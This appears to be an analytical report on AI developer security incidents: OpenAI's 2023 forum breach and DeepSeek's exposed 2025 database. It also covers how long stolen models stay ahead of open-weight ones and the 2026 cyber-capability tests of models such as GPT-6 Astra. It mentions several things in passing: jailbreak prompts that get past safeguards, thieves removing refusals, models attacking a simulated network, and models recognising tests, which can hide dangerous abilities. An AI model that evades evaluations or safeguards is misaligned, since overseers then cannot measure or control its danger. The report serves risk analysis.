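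In July 2024, two days before the Times published its report, an engineer pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations without encryption, a basic mistake that OpenAI then fixed, according to Morris. By then OpenAI had created a safety and security committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. Neither fact is strong evidence about the messaging system in early 2023.

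### What a stolen idea is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how a stolen insight differs from stolen weights with the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. Someone who stole the method before its inventors published it would not have had a chatbot, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on.

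The rate of algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of how much a stolen insight could help. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, then *m* months of progress are equivalent to multiplying computing power by 2^(*m*/8). A rival that gained a year of progress would do as well as if it had 2.8 times the computing power. If the details from OpenAI's forum saved a rival two months, the gain would equal about 19% more computing power.

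Nobody knows whether the details saved anyone any time. The calculation also assumes that the rival has the chips and engineers to use the information and would not have found the same improvements during those two months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an insight's shelf life, the period in which it gives an advantage, can range from weeks to years.

Aschenbrenner thought this kind of theft got too little attention. He estimated that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 3.2 each year (half an order of magnitude), so a lead of two to four years would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

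Patel was less sure that secrecy would preserve such a lead. Several groups often invent the same thing at about the same time, as happened with the light bulb, and a rival with different chips would have to rework whatever it stole. Patel also doubted that a thief could copy the best researchers' intuition from a document.

Aschenbrenner replied that the basic approach is quick to explain, but many smaller details also have to be right. The work also takes practical engineering skill, which he expected China to develop on its own. He compared this to the Second World War, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor but did not publish the result. German scientists had ruled graphite out after faulty measurements, and lost time on heavy water instead.

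The forum could have held material from any of these layers. A short message is enough to reveal a basic approach, and discussions among colleagues often include small details that never get into a published paper, though reading them would not give someone an engineer's experience.

### Why outsiders cannot see the damage

After the LLaMA leak, researchers could identify the models behind criminal chatbots, and Miqu's users could recognise Mistral's instruction format. A stolen insight may leave no such evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights, such as a subtle training trick, are practically invisible from outside a company.

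If a rival used an idea from OpenAI's forum and released a better model two months early, outsiders could not easily tell whether the rival had stolen the idea, found it independently, read it in a paper or hired someone who already knew it. The rival's own engineers might not know either, if a manager passed on the idea without saying where it came from.

A developer can try to detect the use of stolen ideas with a "canary trap", one of the measures in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scale. The company plants false information and watches for it to turn up elsewhere, which serves roughly the same purpose as a watermark in model weights. But the scale places canary traps at level 4, well above ordinary security, and a thief who tests an idea before using it may discard the false part.

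Insights are also harder to confine than weights, because researchers have to discuss them to do their jobs. The experts at the workshop behind Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something in casual conversation.

Such a leak may leave no record. Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party, Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard this, but Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied it through representatives. A chip count is not an algorithmic insight, but a training secret shared in conversation would be just as hard to trace.

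Aschenbrenner told Patel about an indictment of a man accused of stealing important AI code. The man had allegedly avoided triggering the company's monitoring simply by pasting the code into Apple's Notes app and exporting it as a PDF.

The lack of reported harm is weaker evidence here than it was for LLaMA. People had looked for widespread spam from LLaMA and had some way of finding it, so the lack of reports was decent evidence against it. After the OpenAI intrusion, there would probably be no reports whether the stolen details were worthless or saved a competitor months of work. A disaster would be easier to see, but investigators still might not be able to trace it to a forum post from 2023.

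### How much the barrier explains

The best evidence for the security explanation is that the forum was separate from the model systems. If the two anonymous sources are right, the intruder could read employees' discussions of OpenAI's models but could not take the models themselves.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the hacker tried to go further, which nobody outside OpenAI seems to know. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the hacker tried to reach the model systems, and that a weak barrier would have failed half the time. The systems would then have stayed safe in 90% of cases even with a weak barrier. If the hacker certainly tried, that figure falls to 50%, and the systems' safety is much stronger evidence that the barrier was strong. OpenAI may have login records that would help show whether the hacker tried, but it has not published any.

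A break-in to a messaging system can also start a longer attack. Employees sometimes send each other passwords or describe how internal systems work, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real attackers usually combine several methods. The barrier therefore depended partly on what employees had posted.

The break-in itself counts against the security explanation, especially if OpenAI was right that the hacker was a private individual. On Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scale, a level 2 system should stop most attacks by one capable professional who spends several weeks and up to $10,000. If someone with those resources got into the forum, its protection was probably below level 2, though even a good level 2 system will sometimes fail and some individuals are unusually skilled. If the hacker secretly worked for a government, the break-in reflects less badly on OpenAI's security team,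 but the decision not to call the FBI looks much worse.

Level 2 consists of ordinary measures, such as limiting access by role, using encrypted channels, training staff in security and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the measures at the lower levels closely match industry best practice, and that most leading developers might already be using them. Their judgement is cautious and dates from 2026, so it is weak evidence about what OpenAI had in place three years earlier.

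A lab can also have these measures without applying them everywhere. The experts in the study thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and employees who fall for tricks. These attacks work mainly because defenders make mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider blind spots the most important concern at level 2, and OpenAI's "underlying security issue" may have been such a blind spot.

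A barrier around the model systems could not protect the insights, because employees were discussing them on the forum. For a break-in to expose less, OpenAI would have had to divide the discussions among smaller groups. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend formal groups with lists of authorised members and monitoring of what passes between groups. These restrictions make it harder for researchers to combine ideas from different projects, and the experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the stricter measures outweighed the drawbacks.

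Dividing up the discussions would not stop a spy in the right group. OpenAI cannot lawfully refuse to employ people because of their nationality, and Knight told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" even though hiring them brought some risks. Aschenbrenner thought private companies could still do much better. He pointed to trading firms, which often keep their secrets for years even though an hour's call with a competitor could give away most of a firm's advantage.

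Another weakness of the security explanation is that a theft of the weights might not have led to severe harm either. Aschenbrenner himself told Patel in 2024 that it did not matter much if someone stole GPT-4's weights. He wanted developers to start protecting weights because good security would take years to build and he expected far more powerful models by 2027. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also thought in 2024 that a theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful.

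So the barrier may well have saved OpenAI from an expensive loss, but it probably did not prevent a disaster. It did not limit the use of the details the hacker had already taken, and OpenAI could not get them back by closing the hole. Whether they caused any later harm depended on what the hacker did with them and what other people were able to build.

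## A DeepSeek database left open to the internet, 2025

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's databases on the open internet with no password. They told DeepSeek, which closed the database, and Wiz published its account on 29 January.

### What Wiz found

DeepSeek had just become famous. Its chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and its new model, R1, rivalled one of OpenAI's leading models at what DeepSeek claimed was a fraction of the cost. Wiz decided to check how secure DeepSeek looked from outside.

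Wiz found the database within minutes. It started by listing about 30 DeepSeek web addresses that anyone could reach. Most belonged to things that should be public, such as the chatbot, a status page and instructions for programmers. But Wiz also found two open network ports that ordinary websites don't use, and both led to the database.

The database held logs, which are records of a program's activity. One table had more than a million entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys, and operational details such as the folder structure of DeepSeek's servers. The chats Wiz looked at were in Chinese, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, but Wiz thought there could be chats in other languages.

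Wiz wrote that, besides reading the logs, anyone could take full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server it ran on. Its researchers looked only at the database's contents, because they considered more intrusive tests unethical. It is therefore unknown how far an intruder could have gone into DeepSeek's other systems.

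Almost everything known about the exposure comes from Wiz, which sells protection against this kind of mistake, so it has some reason to make it sound serious. DeepSeek has not offered a competing account. It fixed the problem quickly, which suggests that Wiz's basic claim was right but does not confirm what Wiz thought an intruder might have done next.

### How DeepSeek closed the database

Wiz did not know whom to tell, since DeepSeek reportedly had no public relations staff. The researchers sent their findings to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could connect to the company. Futurism, citing an interview in Wired, reports that they guessed some of them. Nobody replied, but Silicon UK reports that the database was closed within half an hour.

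Other accounts give slightly different times, but all are fast for a response to a message from a stranger. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the response took less than an hour, according to Satter's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* gives the time as "within hours".

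But the database may have been open for much longer before that. CyberScoop reported that Wiz found it earlier in January but didn't give the day, and nobody has said when it first became reachable. If it was open for three weeks, DeepSeek's half hour was about 0.1% of that time. The oldest log entry, from 6 January, doesn't show when the exposure began, because DeepSeek could have opened the database later, or opened it earlier and deleted older logs.

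Luttwak thought the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it before Wiz. Nir Ohfeld, who leads Wiz's research on security flaws, told Wired that exposures like this usually turn up in a neglected service after hours of scanning, but this one was "at the front door", Futurism reports.

In the week that Wiz published its findings, DeepSeek paused new sign-ups because of what it called a "large-scale malicious attack" (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users' chat histories*). No report connects that attack to the database, but the attack makes it less plausible that only well-meaning people were examining DeepSeek's systems.

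DeepSeek may have records of who connected to the database. It has not published any, so nobody outside the company knows whether others got in before Wiz. News reports from that week, and from a Korean investigation three months later, mention no misuse of the data. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone blackmailed with their private chats might not know where the blackmailer got them.

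### What an intruder could have taken

DeepSeek had already published R1's weights, so a thief had no reason to steal them. The open database compromised users' privacy and exposed some keys and a possible way into other systems.

Employees of the US Department of Defense used DeepSeek's chatbot for about two days before the department began blocking it on 28 January, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how governments responded to the company. Nobody has reported that their messages were in the database, but a log of this kind could contain government or business secrets as well as what people tell chatbots about their health, money and jobs.

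Users could avoid this risk by downloading DeepSeek's open models and running them on their own computers, which would have kept their chats off DeepSeek's servers. In comments to Crouse (2025) for *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History*, Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who wrote up the discovery, recommended that companies host models themselves.

The keys included tokens that let customers' programs use DeepSeek's models, according to Silicon UK. A thief could have used one to run the models at a customer's expense. A key to DeepSeek's internal systems would have been more valuable, but it is unclear whether the database contained a working one. DeepSeek has not said whether it cancelled the exposed keys.

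The possible route into other systems is the hardest part to assess, because it could have led to unreleased models or training methods, or nowhere. The logs themselves revealed enough technical information for Wiz's researchers to conclude that DeepSeek had modelled its infrastructure very closely on OpenAI's, Futurism reports. That finding probably concerns how DeepSeek delivered its models to customers more than how it trained them.

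### Why losing chats differs from losing a dangerous model

When a company exposes private data, it mainly harms the people in the records. The harm grows as outsiders read or copy more records, so closing the database protects people whose records are still untouched, as well as future users. The company can also warn the people affected so they can change their passwords and watch for fraud.

Some harm may have occurred even if Wiz was the only visitor. *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, treats the exposure of users' messages as a direct harm to their privacy. That view is reasonable, since most people would object to a stranger reading their chats, even one with good intentions.

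If someone stole a dangerous model, the victims could be people who have never heard of its developer. As with LLaMA, fixing the security flaw after the first copy is out would achieve little. Warning the public would also help much less, because no one would know whom the thief planned to attack, or how.

A half-hour response therefore helps much more when the exposed files are chat logs than when they are the weights of a dangerous model. Suppose a thief needs two hours to copy the files and someone raises the alarm after three. A response half an hour later would still protect users' later conversations, but it would be too late to protect the weights because the thief would already have a full copy.

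Wiz drew a different lesson from the incident, arguing that people pay too much attention to "futuristic threats" from AI when the real dangers often come from basic mistakes, such as leaving a database open. Wiz may well be right that basic mistakes are more common. But they can also expose a dangerous model if the unprotected server holds one, so a developer worried about futuristic threats has even more reason to avoid basic mistakes.

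### What regulators did about it

No regulator appears to have ruled on this exposure, although several investigated DeepSeek at about the same time. Italy's data protection authority wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January to ask what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China, according to Christakis and Raj. That was the day before Wiz published, although the OECD entry gives the impression that the exposure prompted the authority's questions. Italy banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data two days after the letter. The authority did find that DeepSeek had breached European rules on data security, but on the grounds that it stored data in China.

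South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), came closer when it published the results of an inspection in April 2025. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek fixed several security flaws during the inspection, including problems with access controls on its development systems. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) says foreign media had already criticised the flaws. The open database could well have been among them, since one of the two addresses where Wiz found it had a name that suggests a development system, but neither account identifies it.

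The PIPC was firmer about data that DeepSeek had sent abroad on purpose than about its security failings. The regulator recommends "correction" for clear violations of the law, and "improvement" where a violation is unclear but the company should still do better. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, it recommended improvement for DeepSeek's security and correction for practices that included sending users' messages to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

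In 2026, however, the PIPC announced penalties against three Korean companies that lacked adequate safeguards, such as access controls on systems holding personal information. One of them, the household goods maker LocknLock, was fined 508.4 million won after hackers broke in through flaws in its email server and copied its membership database. That took more work than getting into DeepSeek's database would have, because DeepSeek's was open to the internet.

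Thieves are known to have taken LocknLock's data, but no one has shown that a thief found DeepSeek's database. If the PIPC gave weight to that difference, it may partly explain why DeepSeek was treated more leniently. Other differences could also matter, such as how many Koreans each case affected and how the law treats foreign companies.

### Whether outside researchers make ordinary security enough

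The exposure was a failure of ordinary security. The database lacked access control, which RAND expects for weights even at SL1. Nagli gave Crouse similarly basic advice, recommending strict access controls, encryption, and dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.

Someone could still defend ordinary security by defining it to include the independent researchers who catch companies' mistakes. Every company makes mistakes, and these researchers look for them, report them privately and publish only after the company has fixed them. Many companies invite such reports, and some pay for them. On this view, the process worked at DeepSeek, because Wiz noticed the mistake within minutes of looking and DeepSeek corrected it within about half an hour of hearing about it. Crouse relies on the same process when advising companies to wait before adopting new AI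 products, so that researchers have time to find the flaws.

Without Wiz, the database would probably have stayed open for longer, and DeepSeek deserves some credit for acting on an unexpected message from strangers. But DeepSeek seems to have done little to make such help likely. A company that relies on outside researchers would normally publish an address for their reports, but Wiz had to search LinkedIn for a contact.

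Wiz also started looking only after DeepSeek became famous, when the database may already have been open for weeks. Fame attracts attackers as well as researchers, so someone finds a flaw sooner, but the first person to find it is not much more likely to be honest.

Suppose honest and malicious searchers are equally good at finding open databases, but there are twice as many honest ones. An honest searcher will then come first two times out of three. The chance that honest searchers come first in all of five separate exposures is (2/3)^5, or about 13%. The real ratio could be much better or worse, but if a company keeps leaving databases open, a malicious searcher will eventually find one first.

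A company might accept those odds for chat logs. If a thief reaches the data first in one case out of three, some customers suffer, but the company can apologise, compensate them and improve its security. A developer whose model could help someone cause mass casualties cannot wait until after a theft to improve, because the first theft could lead to those casualties.

Outside researchers can also find only some kinds of weakness. Wiz could find DeepSeek's database because it was reachable from the internet. Scanning would not have revealed that an approved researcher was about to share LLaMA, or that an employee of Mistral's customer would post miqu. Researchers who follow ethical rules also stop investigating early, as Wiz did, so they may report an exposed system without learning what it contains.

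This incident therefore gives the security explanation limited support. DeepSeek's response may have protected many users, but its defences did not stop the first visitor, and Wiz chose to hold back. The weak-asset explanation better accounts for the lack of a disaster, at least for what Wiz saw, because a criminal who copied every log entry could have hurt many of DeepSeek's users but could not have caused mass casualties. It is unknown whether the same holds for whatever lay beyond the database, because Wiz rightly did not run the test needed to find out.

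## How dangerous the leaked assets were, and what developers hold now

Skilled misuse may go unreported, but tests of what models can do don't rely on such reports. Tests from 2023 and 2024 mostly support the explanation that the leaked assets were weak. By late 2026, however, the leading developers held models that did far better at some dangerous tasks.

### What models could do in 2023 and 2024

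*LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest version of LLaMA answered 63.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing would score 25%. It solved 10.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems and 23.7% of 164 short programming tasks. Eleven days after the LLaMA torrent appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported scores of 86.4% on MMLU and 67% on the programming tasks.

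The programming score is based on only 164 tasks, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 6.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. A more serious limitation is that these exams were not designed to measure danger. A model that fails three out of four short programming tasks is unlikely to write sophisticated malware on its own, but it might still help a criminal in ways the exams did not cover.

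Biological weapons were a bigger worry than malware. In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND each published an experiment on this risk. Both measured how much a language model added by comparing people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet.

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4. The participants answered questions about the stages of making and releasing a biological agent, and graders marked the answers out of ten. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

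An experiment with about 25 people in each group will usually detect an effect only if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary. GPT-4 could therefore have given moderate help that the experiment missed. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests. This makes their result especially relevant to theft, because a thief could remove the refusals too. But answering questions is only part of making a weapon, and OpenAI did not test whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

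*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND experiment in which 12 teams of three planned a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models, with four teams using each. Experts scored how feasible the plans were. Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model, and they noted that the models mostly repeated information already online.

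This experiment was even less sensitive than OpenAI's. Comparing four teams with four others usually detects only differences larger than two standard deviations. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the models of 2023 did not turn novices into capable attackers, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all.

The Star reported that in June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, thought a theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful. She said it might speed something up for a bad actor later on, but called this "really speculative". As president, she had reasons to sound reassuring, but the published experiments also suggested that the harm would be limited.

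LLaMA was much weaker than GPT-4, so if GPT-4 gave biologists little measurable help, the leaked LLaMA probably gave less. Miqu was closer to GPT-4 on some tests, but nobody seems to have tested it for dangerous abilities.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Leaking even a capable model adds little harm if people can soon download a similar one legally, as they could once Meta released Llama 2. Several groups now measure how far open-weight models typically lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

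Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It based this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its overall measure of what models can do. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a different index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and showed the lag shrinking from nearly ten months around December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

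The lag seems to be longer for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Three months earlier, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

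These estimates depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, intentionally or not. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity, the opposite of what Epoch AI's two figures suggest.

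Suppose someone steals a closed model one month after its release, and an open-weight model matches it 6.5 months after its release, the middle of Epoch AI's range. The stolen copy then gives the thief an advantage for 5.5 months. More generally, the advantage lasts

*W* = *L* − *t*

months, where *L* is the lag and *t* is the time since the developer released the model. If the thief can do at most *D* of extra damage per month, the theft's marginal harm is at most *D* × *W*. With extra damage of $10 million a month, that comes to $55 million.

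This figure is probably too high for ordinary crime, because open-weight models improve gradually and the thief's advantage should shrink before it disappears. But if the private benchmarks are more accurate and the lag is ten months, the same theft could do up to $90 million of extra damage.

The benefit of a stolen copy also depends on who gets it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled how long different people would take to get an equivalent of a restricted model by other means. If λ is the average yearly rate at which someone would obtain an equivalent, the chance that they still lack one after *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries is λ = 0.95, which gives a 62% chance that they still lack an equivalent after six months and 39% after a year. For an opportunistic criminal with no other route, the chance stays close to 100%.

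Those rates are assumptions, and Commey used them to study deliberate releases. But a public leak like LLaMA's works much like a release, so it would give the most new ability to people who could not have got a similar model themselves. If an intelligence service steals a model and keeps it secret, the theft may add less to what the service could soon do anyway. Defenders also gain nothing from a secret theft, though they could study and use a model that had leaked publicly.

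### Where the time limit fails

The calculation assumes that the thief takes a model the developer has already released. If the model is still internal, *t* is negative and the advantage lasts longer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company began widespread internal use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. With a lag of 6.5 months from the announcement, someone who stole the model on the first day of internal use would have had an advantage for almost eight months.

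A stolen copy is also more dangerous than the version customers use, because its developer can't monitor its use or cut off abusers. Many criminals in 2023 didn't need stolen weights, since they could get around a commercial model's restrictions with carefully written prompts. That may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests in a test of such prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If commercial safeguards keep improving, criminals will have more reason to want a copy without them.

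The safeguards on open-weight models are much weaker. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. So once an open-weight model is as capable as a stolen one, avoiding safeguards no longer gives the thief much of an advantage.

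Before then, a lead of a few months can be enough for a disaster. The lag limits how long the thief has an advantage, but the limit on damage, *D* × *W*, is reassuring only if *D*, the extra damage per month, is small. An attack on a power network might take a week, and a better open-weight model five months later would not undo it.

The lag could also change. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in hacking ability, including Mythos Preview's. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. If other companies do the same with dangerous models, a stolen model will stay valuable for longer.

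Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, took the opposite view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He argued that freely available models had caught up enough that restricting Mythos no longer made much difference. Some evidence supports this. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

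If Uren is right, a theft adds little harm because everyone already has dangerous tools. That would weaken the case for guarding the weights. The situation was very different in 2023, when a leak added little harm because the available models, including the leaked one, could not do much.

### How developers' ratings of their own models changed

In May 2025, 11 months after Amodei's reassurance, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard than its earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had prepared the standard because it expected models in the near future to need it. The previous standard was meant to stop opportunistic attempts to steal weights, and the new one to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. The new standard included more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to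 authorise access to the weights.

The protections against misuse focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the new standard, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it did not. The change therefore shows that Anthropic was less sure its models were harmless, not that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon.

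Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger from Mythos Preview. In testing, and without human help, the model found and exploited zero-day flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided not to release it generally and gave a limited number of partners access for defensive work, but some other people got access without permission.

Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for managing severe risks, did not require this restriction. The company still judged the risk of catastrophe, including from biological weapons, to be low, though it was less confident in some of its conclusions than before. It worried mainly that attackers could use the model to exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

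OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra went further. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems and build working attacks on those flaws. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. During a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in the Chrome browser, Astra also found and used two zero-day flaws. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer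 when the browser opened a file.

In August, OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Staff had therefore been using the model before OpenAI had fully protected it to that standard. An intruder who reached the weights in that period could have taken a model far more dangerous than LLaMA.

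OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September after judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists monitoring of what the model does and stronger resistance to misuse among these safeguards. That judgement does not apply to a stolen copy, because a thief could train away the refusals and would not run OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI's rating contradicts the assumption that future assets will be about as harmless as past ones, unless the company greatly overestimated what Astra could do.

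### The UK institute's test

AISI provided an outside check in December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker to find.

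The models started with a computer connected to the network and no passwords. AISI told them to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network by recovering a scrambled copy of an administrator's password, and gave them no further guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models ran experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

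| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a true success rate of only about 78% could plausibly succeed in 12 of 12 attempts, so the test does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. It does show that a small lag between models can hide a large difference in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was only one step behind GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's series, but it failed every time, while Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A thief with Astra would have had an ability that users of the older model lacked.

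The low cost also matters, because at $168 per run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. In the 5.5 months of the earlier example, one copy working continuously could finish about 260 runs of median length, and a thief with enough chips could run many copies at once.

AISI made the test easier than a real attack in several ways, some by accident. A mistake in the network's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer computers. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models in effect started as intruders who already had a foothold. AISI had also turned off a Windows password protection because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated software defended the computers, but no security team watched for the attack or tried to stop it.

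The network was also unusually small and used no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so a customer using the public version should find such an attack harder. But turning the safeguards off makes the test more relevant to theft, since a thief would also have them off.

A developer's network also holds sensitive research. If models like Astra can move through a company's internal network after getting a foothold, they could also help attackers steal the next model. Ordinary security might then become less effective just as the weights it protects become more dangerous, though developers can use such models to find and fix weaknesses in their own security.

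### Stronger models inside the companies

More capable models than Astra already existed when AISI published its results. In November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic held unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that researchers had not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests. Axios relied on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

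In the replies quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, neither company denied that such models existed. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back releases even at a commercial cost.

Axios also reported a debate over keeping future models for internal use only. This would stop customers from misusing them, but it would make stealing the weights more attractive, because outsiders might have no other way to use the models freely. Business Today reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training of a recent model to strengthen security, which suggests the company thought its existing protections were inadequate for that model.

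Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead these models are in dangerous abilities. If one were six months ahead of the best public model, someone who stole it would skip a lag of more than a year, instead of 6.5 months.

### Whether the ratings exaggerate the danger

Sceptics can point out that developers set their own thresholds and decide when a model has crossed them, and that a frightening rating may attract attention and customers. Companies also sometimes act because they cannot rule out a danger, which is a much weaker finding than confirming one.

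A model that can hack into a company's network also can't necessarily cause a disaster. A break-in may be expensive for the company, but it is not severe harm in itself. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the result did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial ones.

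Another outside tester, the security company Irregular, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws and might pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets and was almost no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion. The result on hardened targets is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating, which refers specifically to well-protected targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or Irregular's targets may have been better protected.

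Evidence from real attacks gives the sceptics more support. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in April 2026 that models like Mythos were "not finding new attacks" and were only exposing more security flaws. He therefore did not yet consider AI a national security threat, according to Clarke in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*. The NCSC reached a similar conclusion from 337 incidents in its annual review in November. *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a summary by the trade association techUK, reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible, and that most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses.

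But a familiar kind of attack can still cause a disaster. If a model finds familiar weaknesses much faster and in many more places, attackers can hit more targets before defenders fix those weaknesses. Horne also called the models "warning shots" and urged organisations to update their defences with ten times the urgency.

By December the NCSC was more worried. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. He stressed that AISI's test did not prove the models could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also expected open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027, which would end a thief's advantage by making those abilities available to everyone.

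Tests can understate danger as well as exaggerate it. AISI thought the Astra models could probably do more than its results showed, and a person guiding them might get even more out of them. Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

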